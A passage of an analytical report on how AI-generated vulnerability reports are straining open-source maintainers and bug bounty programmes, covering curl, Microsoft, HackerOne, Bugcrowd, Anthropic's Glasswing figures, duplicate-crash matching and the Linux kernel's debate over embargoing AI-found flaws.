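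Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but outsiders can now help assess the reports, write fixes and check the advisories. However, attackers also get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before users can update. He described the change as a matter of survival and said more changes might follow.

### FFmpeg, libxml2 and the question of who should do the fixing

Curl can pay some of its people to work full time, but two disputes in 2025 involved projects that relied more heavily on volunteers.

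The first was about FFmpeg, which decodes video for a large share of the world's media players and websites. Google's Big Sleep found a memory flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format used in 1990s LucasArts games. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in code that people had written as a hobby, then leaving volunteers to repair them against a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money along with its reports. They also called the finding "CVE slop". It was not slop as the term is used here, because the flaw was real, and the developers were objecting to an accurate report that came without a fix.

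Google had made the case for its deadlines before the argument began. Its security researchers normally publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it. In July 2025 they also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product had the flaw, without describing the flaw itself. They argued that fixes often take too long to reach users because companies that build a library into their own products are slow to pick them up, and that early notice gives those companies time to prepare. Another argument for reporting a flaw even without a patch is that it exists whether or not Google looks for it, and an attacker with similar tools could find it. Neither argument settles who should pay for the repair. Google's OSS-Fuzz service now sends patches with some of the crashes it reports, which partly meets the developers' demand.

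The second dispute was about embargoes. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library that many programs and operating systems use to read XML, a common data format. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public immediately and fixing them when he had time. He was spending several hours a week on other people's security reports, most of them about non-critical problems, which he considered unsustainable for an unpaid volunteer. He stepped down as maintainer later that year. Although he was objecting to unpaid hours and secrecy rather than AI, his case shows that even a modest number of ordinary reports can exhaust a project that depends on one person.

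### How widespread is the problem?

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were also getting more and better reports, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific. The people who answered were mostly contacts of his, and those who had seen nothing unusual had little reason to reply.

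In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, said that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now receive hundreds at once. He suggested that each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours, so a hundred would take five to twenty weeks of full-time work. These are one official's estimates, but he hears from many projects. The article also quotes James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster and was hoping not to become the next target, which suggests that the surge in reports had not yet reached every small project.

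The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, published a broader survey in October 2026. Its research arm asked 234 contributors and maintainers how generative AI was affecting their work, including the number of contributions, review times, their concerns and their projects' rules. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes) were low-quality AI slop, according to *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* (Rudra, 2026).

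| | Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors | All respondents or maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of slop in pull requests | 31% | 25% |
| Receive more contributions than before | 69% | 59% |

Among maintainers of large projects, 64% said reviews now took longer, and 63% named burnout as a concern, slightly more than the 60% who named the quality of contributions. Code quality is still the main worry on smaller projects, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. The answers suggest that large projects are coping worse despite having more reviewers to share the work, perhaps because well-known projects attract more newcomers. Most maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, and more thought new contributors needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less.

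The estimate of a quarter is much less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from 111 people's impressions rather than a count of pull requests. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media, and partners such as Red Hat, a software company that sponsored the survey. Maintainers who were annoyed by AI contributions may have been more willing to answer, and those too busy to fill in a questionnaire are missing.

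The figure also covers pull requests, not vulnerability reports. A pull request contains a proposed change, which a maintainer can accept, improve or reject. With a vulnerability report, the maintainer has to establish whether there is a danger, and the report may not include a change. Stenberg's October slides show the overload at curl only in vulnerability reports, not in pull requests or ordinary bug reports.

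The word "slop" adds to the confusion. The two articles about the survey describe its category differently. Rudra writes of low-quality AI slop, while Zorz writes of changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good code written with AI. Stenberg uses the word for reports that are wrong or misleading, and he objects when people apply it to the accurate AI-written reports that curl now receives. The survey's figure (a quarter of pull requests) and curl's figure (a fifth of reports in early 2025) measure different things.

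## What do the figures from bounty platforms and companies show?

Most of the curl figures are estimates by one maintainer, Stenberg, for one project. Large companies and bounty platforms handle far more reports and record a verdict on each, so they can count what he had to estimate. But they choose which figures to publish, and some sell triage services.

### Microsoft receives about 10,000 reports a month

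Microsoft checks the reports about its own products, fixes the flaws and pays the bounties. At Offensive AI Con, a security conference, Joe Miller gave a talk about running that queue. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, heard it, and Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, passed on the numbers that stuck:

- Reports had risen tenfold, to around 10,000 a month.
- The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%.
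- An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist.

The share of reports with nothing to fix can nearly halve while the hours wasted on them rise almost sixfold. If 24% of 10,000 monthly reports have nothing to fix, those 2,400 reports take 2,400 hours at an hour each, roughly the full-time work of 15 engineers. Before a tenfold rise, Microsoft would have received about 1,000 reports a month. Even if 42% of those had nothing to fix, they would have taken only 420 hours.

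This calculation is rough. Ellis doesn't say when the tenfold rise began or when the share peaked, and an hour may be too much for obvious junk, which can be closed quickly. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, a marketing page, says HackerOne cut its validation time from 20 minutes per report to 5. At five minutes each, the 2,400 reports would take 200 hours. But five minutes is probably an average over all reports, and proving that a plausible flaw does not exist takes longer.

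The other 7,600 reports are not all new vulnerabilities either. Some may be duplicates or bugs too minor to matter, and Ellis gives no breakdown. Microsoft paid for only 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That is about a quarter of the number that now arrive in a month, but the comparison does not give an acceptance rate, because AI-driven reports surged late in that year and a real flaw may not qualify for a bounty. Microsoft also widened its eligibility rules halfway through the year, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

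Microsoft's own public statement, *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026), is much vaguer. It says reports have been "steadily climbing for several years" and credits better automation, more researchers and wider use of AI, rather than any one model. A steady climb does not sound like a tenfold rise, so either most of the growth came after May or Miller was counting from a much earlier year.

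### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and some smaller programmes

HackerOne's growth in 2025 was fairly ordinary. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 84,900 valid reports, 7% more than the year before. In spring 2026, the company announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Tony Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's triage operation, then reported another record for July to September, 130% above the same quarter of 2025.

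The 7% is growth in valid reports, while the later percentages cover all submissions, so they don't form a single series. HackerOne said in the spring that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable, and that this share had held steady through the surge. Even at a steady share, more reports mean more work. If 1,000 reports become 1,760, the exploitable ones rise from 250 to 440 and the rest rise from 750 to 1,320.

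Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and calls January the "human-only submission era", but curl took its reports through HackerOne in 2025, and Stenberg already thought a fifth of them were AI slop. February is better understood as the month when the volume became a problem for the whole platform. The volume affected public programmes more than private ones, and programmes covering open-source code had even higher submission rates.

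Bugcrowd's surge came at about the same time. In March 2026, the number of reports it received more than quadrupled within three weeks, and most proved false, the company said in *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. In 2025, Ellis had seen 500 more submissions a week but no significant spike in slop, according to TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*.

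Bugcrowd looked into who was sending the reports and found that some were novices using AI. Others appeared to be security organisations that sent low-detail reports from several fake accounts and used the triagers' verdicts to train their own AI systems. Such a sender has little reason to care whether a report is right, because even a rejection gives it useful training data, labelled by triagers for free.

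Several companies that receive reports describe similar growth. Elastic, a software company, used to get 600 to 850 a year and saw a huge increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as informative or not applicable. At TrendAI, a security company with its own bounty programme, the incoming rate had "essentially tripled" by April, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. Barry Plunkett, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency project Cosmos Labs, says in an article carried by the exchange MEXC that its reports increased by 900% in a year.

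| Programme | Growth in reports | Period | How many held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tenfold, to about 10,000 a month | Up to October 2026, start unknown | 76% had something to fix |
| HackerOne | 76% | Year on year, spring 2026 | About 25% confirmed exploitable |
| HackerOne | 130% | Year on year, July–September 2026 | "Improving", no figure |
| Bugcrowd | More than fourfold | Three weeks in March 2026 | Less than half |
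| TrendAI | About threefold | Up to April 2026 | No figure |
| Cosmos Labs | Tenfold, to 20–50 a day | Year on year, 2026 | Some valid, no figure |

The last column can't be used to rank the programmes, because its figures don't all measure the same thing. Microsoft might count a harmless bug as something to fix, but HackerOne would not count it as exploitable.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell triage, and Ellis built part of that business. Both companies have an interest in describing a flood of doubtful reports, because it gives customers a reason to buy their services. They also have an interest in appearing to cope, and Lee's update includes many records for speed. The growth in reports is easy to believe because Microsoft, Elastic and Cosmos Labs, which receive them, all describe it. The shares of valid reports are less certain, because each company applies its own definition of validity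 and nobody outside can check the verdicts.

The number of published vulnerabilities has risen too. Monthly CVE entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research described in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Some entries are invented, as the SQLite episode showed, but there would have to be thousands of invented entries a month to explain the doubling. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. The vulnerabilities that AI had probably found were more serious than the rest, with half allowing an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers think this is largely because people choose to point AI agents at sensitive software.

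### Why do programmes reject reports?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports covering 316 programmes. The programmes had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The team wanted to know why reviewers reject reports and whether a language model could predict rejections.

For the reasons, they concentrated on "information disclosure", the most common category, in which a system reveals something it shouldn't. Some of the rejected reports were spam or described problems that nobody could reproduce. Many others described something true that didn't matter:

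- the program revealed its version number, which was already public
- the password in the code was a placeholder for testing
- the behaviour was intended
- the affected system belonged to another company or lay outside the programme's scope
- the flaw was real, but its impact was too low to act on.

These reporters had observed something true but misjudged its security impact, which outsiders often lack the information to assess, so an invalid report is not necessarily slop.

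The team then asked two general language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to classify 1,989 of the reports, and trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on the other 7,953. The last row of the table is a comparison that uses no model.

| Classifier | Invalid reports it caught | Valid reports it wrongly rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 15% | 79% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past verdicts | 43% | 4% | 88% |
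| Accepting everything | 0% | 0% | 86% |

GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, but accepting every report would have been right more often. It missed nearly three quarters of the invalid reports.

GPT-5 did much better with examples. For each information-disclosure report, the team retrieved up to three similar past reports and told GPT-5 how reviewers had judged them and, for the invalid ones, why. In that category, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, while the share of valid reports it wrongly rejected fell from 13% to 11%. It had lacked information about how reviewers reason, and giving it the list of systems that each programme covers didn't help much.

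The sample is unlike a working queue. About 86% of its reports were valid, because people mostly publish their successes, whereas HackerOne confirms exploitable flaws in about a quarter of the reports it receives. The models are also old by now. Lee says HackerOne's agents currently process close to half of all reports, closing clear-cut cases such as duplicates and spam, and are at least as accurate as human analysts on those. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't cover the remaining reports, which are harder to assess.

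The study also suggests that a reporter's reputation may affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the remaining pairs, the two had the same reputation. The team suspects that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust. That is plausible, but an accepted report raises its author's reputation, which would produce some of the pattern even if reviewers weren't lenient. Experienced reporters may also attach better evidence, such as videos, which a comparison of texts misses. In one pair the team describes, the reports went to different organisations, which may have had different standards.

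### Missed flaws and wasted hours

A triager can mistakenly spend time on a report that turns out to be nothing, or dismiss a real flaw. Ellis explains that Bugcrowd and many others designed their queues above all to avoid dismissing real flaws. A false alarm wastes an hour, but when a triager wrongly dismisses a report, the flaw stays in place and the researcher learns that reporting isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

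This was sensible. Suppose missing a real flaw harms a company as much as losing 100 hours of an engineer's time. Then an hour's check is worthwhile for any report with more than a 1% chance of being real, so the company should check nearly every report, including those that are probably wrong.

The calculation assumes that the company has time to check every report. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month and receives 1,000 plausible reports, each of which takes an hour to check. If 200 are real, the team finds all 200. Then reporters get better tools, and the team receives 10,000 reports, 2,000 of them real. The proportion is the same, but the team can check only a tenth of the reports. If it checks them in order of arrival, it finds about 200 real flaws and leaves about 1,800 unread. The team hasn't dismissed any of those flaws, but attackers can exploit them before it reads the reports.

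Ellis says the burdensome reports are the plausible ones that take a skilled person an hour to rule out. There were few of these when people had to write them by hand, but a language model can produce them in any quantity.

A filter would help this team, but it would also make mistakes. Suppose it performed as GPT-5 did with the examples, catching 86% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejecting 11% of the valid ones. About 2,900 of the 10,000 reports would get through, around 1,780 of them real. With its 1,000 hours, the team would now reach about 600 real flaws instead of 200. It would also have thrown away about 220 real flaws without anyone looking at them. That is a good trade for an overwhelmed team and a terrible one for a team with time to spare. (The error rates come from one category of mostly valid reports, so a real queue would give different numbers.)

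Bugcrowd has partly moved away from the old design. Its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues that people should not spend time on a report that lacks a reproducible proof or that software can't validate automatically. This rule would stop most invented vulnerabilities, but it would also favour raw findings over some kinds of analysis. A fuzzer's crash would pass easily, while a report from someone who spent a week working out that a system's design is unsafe would fail if it had no working demonstration.

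### Anthropic's 23,019 candidates

Bounty platforms receive only the findings that reporters choose to submit. Anthropic's published figures start earlier, with everything its models flagged before anyone checked it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before triage.

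Six outside security firms reproduce the candidates they receive, judge whether each is real, and write reports for the maintainers. Help Net Security reports the May counts, and Anthropic (2026) reports the November counts, which include findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
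| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Most of the findings that maintainers had received by November (3,225 of 5,087) came straight from Anthropic without being checked by the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. So not every row is a subset of the one above it.

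In May, outside firms had not reviewed 21,119 of the candidates. If all of those were false, only 7.5% of all the candidates would be real, but if they were as good as the reviewed ones, about 20,900 would be. The 90.8% rate does not show where in that range the true number lies, because the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, as the software supply chain company Echo pointed out when it compiled the figures. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos rated that way, so they could have assessed only about 150 of the 16,817 with lower ratings.

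Reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the 1,752 candidates were both real and at least high in severity, so Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities among the 6,202. This is more reasonable than applying the 90.8% to the whole set, but it still assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

The November figures are mildly encouraging. The firms reviewed about 4,500 more candidates after May and judged roughly 96% of them real. If Anthropic had been sending the best candidates from a fixed pool first, that rate should have dropped. But the pool also grew by 15,000, so the firms may still have been getting the best ones. More than 31,000 candidates had yet to receive an outside review.

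The rates also depend on what counts as real. Anthropic's rate includes duplicates and genuine bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. In the batch that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November, 91% of the findings led to something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Two people could describe that batch accurately and still appear to disagree if one counted real bugs and the other counted vulnerabilities.

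### Few of the reported flaws have fixes

By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities, which were spread over 281 projects, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

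Anthropic offered three explanations in May: many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too many reports before Anthropic added more. The 90 days no longer explain much, because by November every report from May was more than five months old, and even if all 629 fixes belonged to those reports, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them. Unannounced fixes may account for part of the gap. Overload probably accounts for much of the rest, since several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and the share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

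Anthropic now publishes a fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Once the company releases the description, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the text. This makes it harder to rewrite a claim later, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real. The fingerprint is also weak evidence of who found the flaw first, because the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company published the fingerprint.

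A much smaller project had better results. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to look for flaws in the Linux kernel and sent the developers 59 reports. The reports led to 38 fixes and 33 CVE numbers, and the researchers demonstrated eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The fix rate was 64%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The kernel has far more developers than most of the 680 projects that Anthropic had contacted by November, so the comparison isn't fair to Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that AI findings can get fixed at a good rate when developers receive a manageable number and have time to handle them.

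Companies have a similar backlog, even though they pay their engineers. HackerOne (2026) says its customers resolve critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years ago, yet their backlog of valid findings has grown by 131%.

Some of Anthropic's totals fell in November, including the number of findings it had reported to maintainers, mainly because many of those findings turned out to duplicate others of its own. Anthropic had counted the same flaws more than once even though it could compare all of its records. Separate reporters who scan the same code can't see each other's private reports.

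## Why do so many reports describe the same flaw?

A triager who receives two reports has to decide whether they describe one flaw or two. That is often hard, because a single mistake in the code can cause thousands of crashes that look different. Even after careful matching, it remains puzzling that people who have had no contact often report the same flaw within days of each other.

### Four ways to match two crashes

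Suppose a fuzzer saves two pictures that crash the picture library. With the first, the library crashes while copying a row of pixels. With the second, it finishes copying but crashes later, while turning the picture upside down. Both crashes come from the same faulty multiplication.

A tool can compare the crashes by stack trace, the chain of function calls active when the program failed. It usually converts the three to five most recent calls into a short code, called a stack hash, and counts crashes with the same hash as the same flaw. These two crashes happened in different functions, so the tool counts two flaws.

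It can also count two flaws as one. If a separate error in the library's handling of colour tables made the same copying function overflow, a tool that looked only at the last call or two would not distinguish the two flaws. Looking further back would separate them, but would also count any flaw that the program can reach from several places more than once, so some tools calculate both a coarse and a fine hash. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) points out that the method doesn't work at all for stack overflows, which corrupt the record of function calls.

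Another option is to compare the paths the program took through its code. The fuzzer AFL counts a crash as new if the program took a step it hadn't taken in any earlier crash, or skipped one it had taken in all of them. A picture with a comment in its header makes the library run its comment-reading code, so AFL may count a new flaw even though the comment has nothing to do with the crash. It may also miss a second flaw on a path that earlier crashes already covered.

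Once a fix exists, a developer can apply it and open both pictures again. If the program no longer crashes on either, they probably triggered the same flaw. But the result depends on the fix. Refusing every picture wider than 10,000 pixels might also stop crashes from unrelated flaws. If the fix refuses only one exact width, the program would still crash on the other picture, and one flaw would look like two.

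Finally, a person can work out the root cause of each crash. This is closest to what people mean by "the same flaw", but it is slow, and people can still disagree. If a programmer copied the faulty multiplication into two functions, one maintainer might count one flaw and another two, because each copy needs its own repair.

### Nine bugs that looked like thousands

Stack hashing is one of the oldest and most common methods for grouping crash reports. It assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, reported no known direct test of that assumption. Klees and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), treating crashes fixed by the same patch as the same bug.

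Researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that turns a compiler's coded function names back into readable ones, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs. The researchers built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to the code, and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing at a certain version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version.

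A change can also hide a crash by accident, for example by moving data in memory, so the team ran the versions with sanitizers and treated any error report as a crash. They also read each fix to check that it repaired only one bug, and split one large change into five.

| Way of counting | Apparent number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Fixes that stopped the crashes | 9 |
| Different stack hashes, using the last three calls | 595 |
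| "Unique" crashes by AFL's path rule | 57,044 |

Stack hashing overstated the number of bugs by a factor of 66, and the path rule by a factor of more than 6,300. The path figure is somewhat inflated because it adds up many separate runs, and AFL checks for repeats only within a run. The gap is too large for this to matter much, but the test covered only one program.

Stack hashing also merged different bugs. About 16% of the hashes matched more than one bug. One rare bug produced only two crashes, and each shared a hash with another bug, so a triager who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of the rare bug.

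A team that announces hundreds of "unique crashes" may therefore have found only a few bugs. Anthropic's count of candidates may also overstate the number of bugs, because it includes untriaged crashes.

### What does AI matching add?

Many bounty reports don't involve a crash, so there is no stack trace to compare. For example, two people might report that a shop's website lets one customer read another's orders, one in a single sentence and the other in several pages with a video.

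*Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, by Pearson and Russchen, describes an AI agent that HackerOne uses to help find duplicate reports. The agent compares details such as the type of weakness, the attack pattern and the data that the attacker sends. It then suggests earlier reports that may match, with a confidence score and a short explanation, and a person decides whether they do.

The company measured the result in three ways:

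- The median time for checking whether a report was a duplicate fell from 94 seconds to 62.
- The agent suggested at least one match for 92% of the reports.
- With people reviewing them, 80–95% of its suggestions were accurate.

The time saving is believable but small. Saving 32 seconds on each of 1,000 reports would add up to about nine hours. The company did not measure the bigger benefit, which would come from catching a duplicate before an engineer spends an hour reproducing it.

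The other two figures are hard to interpret. If an accurate suggestion means a true duplicate, 74–87% of the reports were duplicates. That seems too high for an ordinary queue, so HackerOne may have tested the agent mainly on duplicates, or may count a suggestion as accurate if the earlier report is only relevant. Pearson and Russchen don't give the number of reports, the share of duplicates that the agent missed, or how often it wrongly matched a new flaw to an old one. A wrong match is more harmful than a missed duplicate, because the finder loses the credit and the flaw may go unfixed.

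### Ten teams look for a hundred flaws

Better matching makes duplicates easier to handle, but people keep sending them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current tools can find, and ten teams each find 30 of them.

If ten teams each report 30 of 100 flaws, they send 300 reports in total. When the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, each team has a 70% chance of missing any given flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so together they find about 97 flaws, and about 203 of their reports (68%) are duplicates. If all ten teams find the same 30 flaws instead, 270 reports (90%) are duplicates and 70 flaws remain undiscovered.

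| Teams | Flaws found, independent searches | Duplicates | Flaws found, identical searches | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 15% | 30 | 50% |
| 5 | 83 | 45% | 30 | 80% |
| 10 | 97 | 68% | 30 | 90% |

Duplicates are therefore common whenever many people search the same code, even if their tools have nothing in common. Only about one of the tenth independent team's 30 reports describes a new flaw. But a maintainer can't tell from a high duplicate rate whether the teams have found nearly all the flaws or keep finding the same third of them.

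Real searches fall between these extremes because some flaws are much easier to find than others. A fuzzer makes its changes at random, yet every run in the cxxfilt experiment found the same three bugs, and no run found all nine.

AI tools probably overlap for a similar reason. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, asked a model running on his own computer to look for a certain class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a flaw that someone else had recently made public.

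### Why the remaining flaws look too few

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of software flaws.

Suppose Team A and Team B each find 30 flaws, and 9 are on both lists. Team B found 9 of Team A's 30 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding the flaws that Team A missed, then its own 30 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

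estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

Now suppose the teams use the same AI model with similar instructions, and 27 flaws are on both lists. The estimate falls to 900 ÷ 27, or about 33. Together the teams have found 33 different flaws (30 + 30 − 27), so they would conclude that they had found them all, but 67 remain. The estimate fails because Team B was much more likely to find a flaw if Team A had also found it.

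Data from a fuzzing experiment show how this might happen. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) compared the fuzzer AFL++ with a modified version of itself on 18 programs for 48 hours. One found 341 bugs and the other 364, with 238 in common. Together they found 467 bugs, and the formula estimates a total of about 520, which would leave about 55 undiscovered. On one of the programs, they found 30 and 28 bugs, and all 28 were shared, so the formula would leave none undiscovered.

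At best, these are estimates of what two closely related fuzzers can find in two days, with bugs counted by stack hash. A different tool may reach code that neither fuzzer could, as Google's AI-written fuzz targets did in heavily fuzzed projects.

### Daily duplicates in the Linux kernel

In the spring of 2026, Tarreau said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week over the following year, with slop accounting for the increase (quoted in Willison, 2026). Since January 2026 it had received five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help. The team also saw duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

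Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's main maintainers, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that by late April, different groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to get a fix merged. In early May, Tarreau wrote in *Documentation* (2026), a thread on the kernel's mailing list, that the team had received about one duplicate a day over the previous week, and up to three reports of one issue within two days.

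On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the project's private list for bug reports "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the post at length. Torvalds blamed "enormous duplication" by different people using the same tools. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports, or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month ago. The list's privacy made the duplication worse, because reporters could not see what others had already sent.

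One duplicate a day among five to ten reports is a rate of 10–20%, which is lower than Torvalds implied. He may have been counting more broadly, since his complaint included reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The volume may also have grown since Tarreau gave the daily figures.

Even a 10–20% duplicate rate is surprisingly high for a program as large as the kernel. Suppose tools could find 2,000 flaws in it, and each of seven daily reports described one at random. Fixes usually go in within days, so duplicates would mainly repeat one of the 50 or so flaws reported in the past week. Each new report would have a 50 in 2,000 chance of doing so, or 2.5%, which would produce a duplicate roughly every six days. Independent searches would produce one a day only if there were about 350 findable flaws.

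The kernel almost certainly contains more flaws than the duplicate reports describe. The number of CVE entries fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026), although many of those fixes probably never went through the security list. *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), reports that an OpenAI experiment found 948 kernel vulnerabilities that let a local user gain extra privileges. The experiment was presented in November, half a year after Torvalds complained about duplicates. Similar searches therefore explain the overlap better than a shortage of flaws does. The obvious reason for similar searches is similar tools, but reporters may also search the same code after somebody publishes a flaw there.

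Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing new ones, and hoped the surge in reports was clearing a long backlog, according to a comment quoted by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*. He may be right, but we can't tell from the duplicates how much of the backlog is left.

### How common are duplicates elsewhere?

Kroah-Hartman described the kernel's duplicates in a thread on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. The thread began in April, when Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote that he was tempted to stop embargoing flaws found with language models. He thought it might be best to assume that anyone else could find them easily. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that people who ask a model similar questions will get similar answers. Clemens Lang of Red Hat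 added that independent groups were reporting the same issues before the embargoes ended.

The most specific figure came from Samba, which lets Linux computers share files with Windows ones. Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. If each of those was reported exactly twice, a quarter of all valid reports were duplicates.

One reporter, posting as ROI AI (2026), disputed that duplicates were common, having seen "little evidence" for the claim. ROI AI had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the maintainers' claim. If 15% of reports were duplicates, a batch of twelve would contain none about one time in seven. A report that nobody called a duplicate could also still be one, and the first person to report a flaw never hears about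 the duplicates that follow.

The maintainers' evidence is also limited, because they gave impressions rather than published counts, and people who had seen no duplicates had less reason to join the discussion. Still, three separate groups described the same thing within a month, and maintainers, unlike reporters, can see everyone's reports.

### Should a flaw found with AI stay secret?

On 6 May, Torvalds proposed that any security bug found with AI should be public. He argued that a bug someone can find with ordinary AI tools isn't a secret, and that keeping it off the public lists only makes it harder to fix.

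Tarreau replied that this was "only 99.9% true". He had found bugs with AI that nobody else had found, and knew that luck and skill with the tool mattered a lot. He wanted an exception for reporters who were fairly confident that nobody would repeat their work, but most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional. Peter Zijlstra (2026), another kernel developer, suggested instead that reports with a complete working attack could go to the private list and the rest could be public.

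The rule includes neither exception. The wording that Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman settled on three days later applies even to reporters with good reason to believe that nobody else knows of the bug, though it includes an instruction not to publish the reproducer.

Kroah-Hartman also argued that AI companies feed their models' output back into later training, which makes the findings public anyway. This is the weakest argument for the rule, because companies differ in what they train on and training is far too slow to explain why two people find the same bug on the same day.

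Joshua Peisach objected that a flaw anyone could find isn't necessarily widely known. Perhaps only a few people know about it until a public report draws everyone's attention to it. Tarreau answered that if one person can find a flaw with a language model, others probably will too, and criminals might have had it for weeks and already be using it. He added that withholding the reproducer would at least slow down unskilled attackers, who he thought did the most damage.

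Peisach's objection is stronger than this answer allows. At the rates that Tarreau and Bagnall described, most flaws were reported only once. Some attackers may have found those flaws too, but attackers don't send reports, so nobody knows how many did. For an attacker who has not found the flaw, reading one e-mail that names the faulty function is much easier than searching the entire kernel.

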